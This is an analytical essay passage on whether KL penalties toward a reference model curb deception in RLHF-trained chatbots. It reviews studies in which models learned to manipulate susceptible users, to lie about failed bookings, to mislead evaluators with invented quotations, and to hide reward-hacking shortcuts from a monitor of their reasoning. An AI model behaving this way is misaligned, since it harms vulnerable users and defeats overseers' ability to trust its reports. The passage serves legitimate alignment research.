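Chatbots are a second source of evidence because developers have often trained them for reward while penalizing them for diverging from an earlier model. Several research groups have trained language models to win approval from real or simulated people, then checked whether the models began to mislead those people.

### How chatbot training resembles anchoring

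A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text, most of it written by people. Developers fine-tune it on example answers and often continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the chatbot from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before RLHF, developers can reduce its reward by λ times its KL divergence from that model.

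This is the objective piKL uses, applied to written answers instead of Diplomacy moves. The resemblance is closest when the reference model directly imitates people. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on answers that people had written.

People who write sample answers are showing how an assistant should behave, so someone who would bluff about the price of a used car can still write an honest answer to a question about selling one. Many reference models have also had safety training and may manipulate less often than people do. That would make them a better starting point than ordinary sales records. But if earlier training has taught the reference model to flatter users more than people would, the penalty for departing from that model does nothing to discourage the flattery.

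Developers adopted the penalty mainly to keep the text readable, since a model trained only to maximize reward can drift into gibberish that the reward model scores highly. A λ high enough to prevent this may still be far too low to keep the model from writing fluent lies.

### Weaker penalties and moving references

Some developers have loosened or removed the penalty when training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a λ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model is supposed to move far from its starting point.

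The largest laboratories disclose less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that its account of the safeguards is vague. He summarizes the training methods as data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without specifying whether Google used a KL penalty or what the reference model was.

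Replacing the reference after each training stage weakens the pull toward the original one. By the formula piKL uses, ten stages with the same reward and the same λ, each starting from the previous stage's result, produce the same final policy as a single stage with a λ one-tenth as large.

The effect is just as strong when each stage has a divergence budget. Suppose the original model carries out a ruinous deception in 1 in 10,000 episodes, and each stage may diverge from the previous one by up to 1 nat. The deception rate can rise to 15.5% after one stage, 79% after two and 100% after three. Every stage stays within its budget, but the final model is 9.2 nats from the original.

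### Rewards that rise and then fall

The best evidence for staying close to a reference model comes from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which tested how the true quality of a model's answers changes as the model optimizes an imperfect score. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model to optimize the smaller models' scores.

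The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimized kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. According to the formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level when the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons.

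These results support keeping the divergence small, but not the penalty itself. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

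Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement. A budget in nats therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of optimization, and they add that a tiny, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small budget.

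*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise and fall also appears in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve fits such methods well, and that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. So a tight budget may favor crude habits, much as the Mixtral teacher used its budget to stay silent.

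None of these experiments measured deception. The gold model only predicted human preferences, so if it gave a higher score to a convincing lie than to a dull truth, the lie would have counted as an improvement.

### Learning to manipulate a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied manipulation directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with these users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. Training then reinforced the top sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the bottom sixteenth, and the next round started from the resulting model.

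| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with a booking | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Trying the act and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

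The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made only some users susceptible and gave the model a short background note on each one. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

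In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the model learned to target susceptible users just as well from an arbitrary clue in the notes, a favorite color of red instead of blue, as from a description of them as gullible. When neither the notes nor the opening messages gave a clue, the model relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

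The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, includes a pull toward a reference model. Williams and colleagues kept the strength of this pull constant, but their published algorithm doesn't show whether the reference model stayed fixed or changed with each round. Either way, the pull was not enough to stop the manipulation.

Even with a hard cap on how much each round of selection can amplify a behavior, repeated rounds can amplify it far more. Keeping the top sixteenth of conversations can multiply a behavior's share of the training examples by at most 16, as in a quantilizer with q at one-sixteenth. But if each new model reproduces what the last round selected, five rounds can multiply the behavior's rate by about a million. An early version of the experiment, which trained only on the top conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

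The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate even when only a small minority of users are susceptible. It doesn't show how often real feedback would teach a model to do this, because the users were simulated and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed.

### Why the average divergence hardly moves

The divergence that developers track during training is an average over conversations, so the model's behavior toward a small group of users has little effect on it. Suppose the reference model encourages a susceptible user's drug habit in 1 reply out of 10,000, and the trained model does so in every reply. The divergence for that user is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats per reply. If the trained model treats everyone else exactly as the reference model does, the average divergence is 9.2 nats times the share of users it manipulates.

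| Share of users manipulated | Average divergence per reply (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 |

Manipulating 2% of users in every reply they receive therefore adds about as much divergence as picking the better of two drafts for every user, which is 0.19 nats by Gao and colleagues' formula. A developer who saw an average of 0.18 nats would have no reason for alarm.

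A limit on average divergence from the reference model lets the model concentrate all of that divergence on the users who are easiest to exploit. If the limit of 0.18 nats applied to each user separately, the model could encourage a susceptible user's habit in at most 3.7% of replies. Capping each reply's probability at 20 times its probability under the reference model would hold the rate to 0.2%, however few users were susceptible.

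With a fixed penalty, by contrast, the reward from manipulating a group and the penalty for doing so are both proportional to the group's size, so size doesn't affect whether the reward outweighs the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the model will manipulate a susceptible user more often than not once doing so raises the reward by about 0.92 points. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would protect a single susceptible user as well as it protects a million, but it would also hold back every useful change of similar size.

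### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Standard tests revealed little of what Williams and colleagues' models had learned. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often stayed about the same, even for models trained only on susceptible users. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. These tests contain few of the cues that triggered the learned behavior.

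Reading real conversations would work better. If the model manipulates 2% of users, a developer who reads 150 random conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The developer also has to recognize the manipulation. That is easy when a chatbot praises a plan to steal medication, but harder when it asks whether the user really wants to travel in such bad weather.

The researchers mixed general safety examples into the training data, which is a little like anchoring the model to good conduct. This improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. General safety examples probably seldom show how to respond to a gullible user who wants permission to gamble.

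The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in several settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. The filter removed the obvious lie, but users still gave poor ratings when they heard about the error.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

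In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

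| Task | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators usually ran. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

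Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup made this outcome likely. (Carroll was also a lead author of the user-feedback study.) The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. It also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

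Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with general chat preferences as the reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people or the other two experiments.

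Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes many evaluators, but it doesn't justify training a model on questions it can't answer. The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, but the original result still shows what can happen when a model has no way to be right and earns reward for seeming right. A seller whose product can't win on its merits is in a similar position.

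The experiment provides little evidence about the strength of an anchor. Wen and colleagues followed common RLHF practice but did not report how strong a KL penalty they used, if any, or how far the models moved from their starting points.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred, with no KL penalty. GPT-4o judged how often the messages were harmful.

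| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

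Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the exception, Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen misrepresented a product in about one more of every 190 sales pitches. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave broadly similar results.

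The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by 5.7%, so these best-known figures make the tradeoff in sales look worse than it was. The sales effect also extended beyond simulated customers. In a test of the other method, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

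Choosing the better of two messages is a very mild form of optimization, which by itself can at most double the rate of any behavior. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose 2.4-fold, so fine-tuning on the chosen posts apparently moved the model further than selection alone would have, with no penalty to limit the change. All the other increases in the table were within the twofold limit, so even a model kept within that limit could have become somewhat more deceptive in every setting.

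### Does a tighter anchor reduce manipulation?

None of these three experiments varied the strength of the anchor, so they can't show whether a tighter one would have helped. The most direct evidence that anchoring helps is a result El and Zou cite from Kaczér and colleagues, who studied models that misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. KL regularization reduced this misbehavior but also made the models perform worse.

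That is encouraging, but the misbehavior came from bad examples, not from a reward for influencing people. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, manipulation was the best way to please susceptible users, so a stronger penalty would not have removed the model's incentive to manipulate them. The loss in performance also matters, because a developer can always reduce manipulation by training the model less.

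A better test would repeat the experiment with 2% susceptible users at several values of λ, once with a fixed reference model and once with a reference model that is updated each round. The researchers would compare the rate of manipulation among susceptible users with the ratings from everyone else. Anchoring would be worthwhile if manipulation fell sharply while the other users' ratings stayed high. If both fell together, the penalty would be no better than stopping training early, as Gao and colleagues found for general quality.

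### When a penalty hides the evidence

A penalty can change what a model writes without removing the behavior behind it, as a recent case at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty targeted signs of cheating in that text rather than distance from a model of human behavior, so it was not a human anchor.

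*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

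If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by the words it used would have seen a large improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common and harder to detect.

Google says it avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence. Reasoning can become misleading even without such training. When Williams and colleagues let a manipulative model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although it had not written out its reasoning during training.
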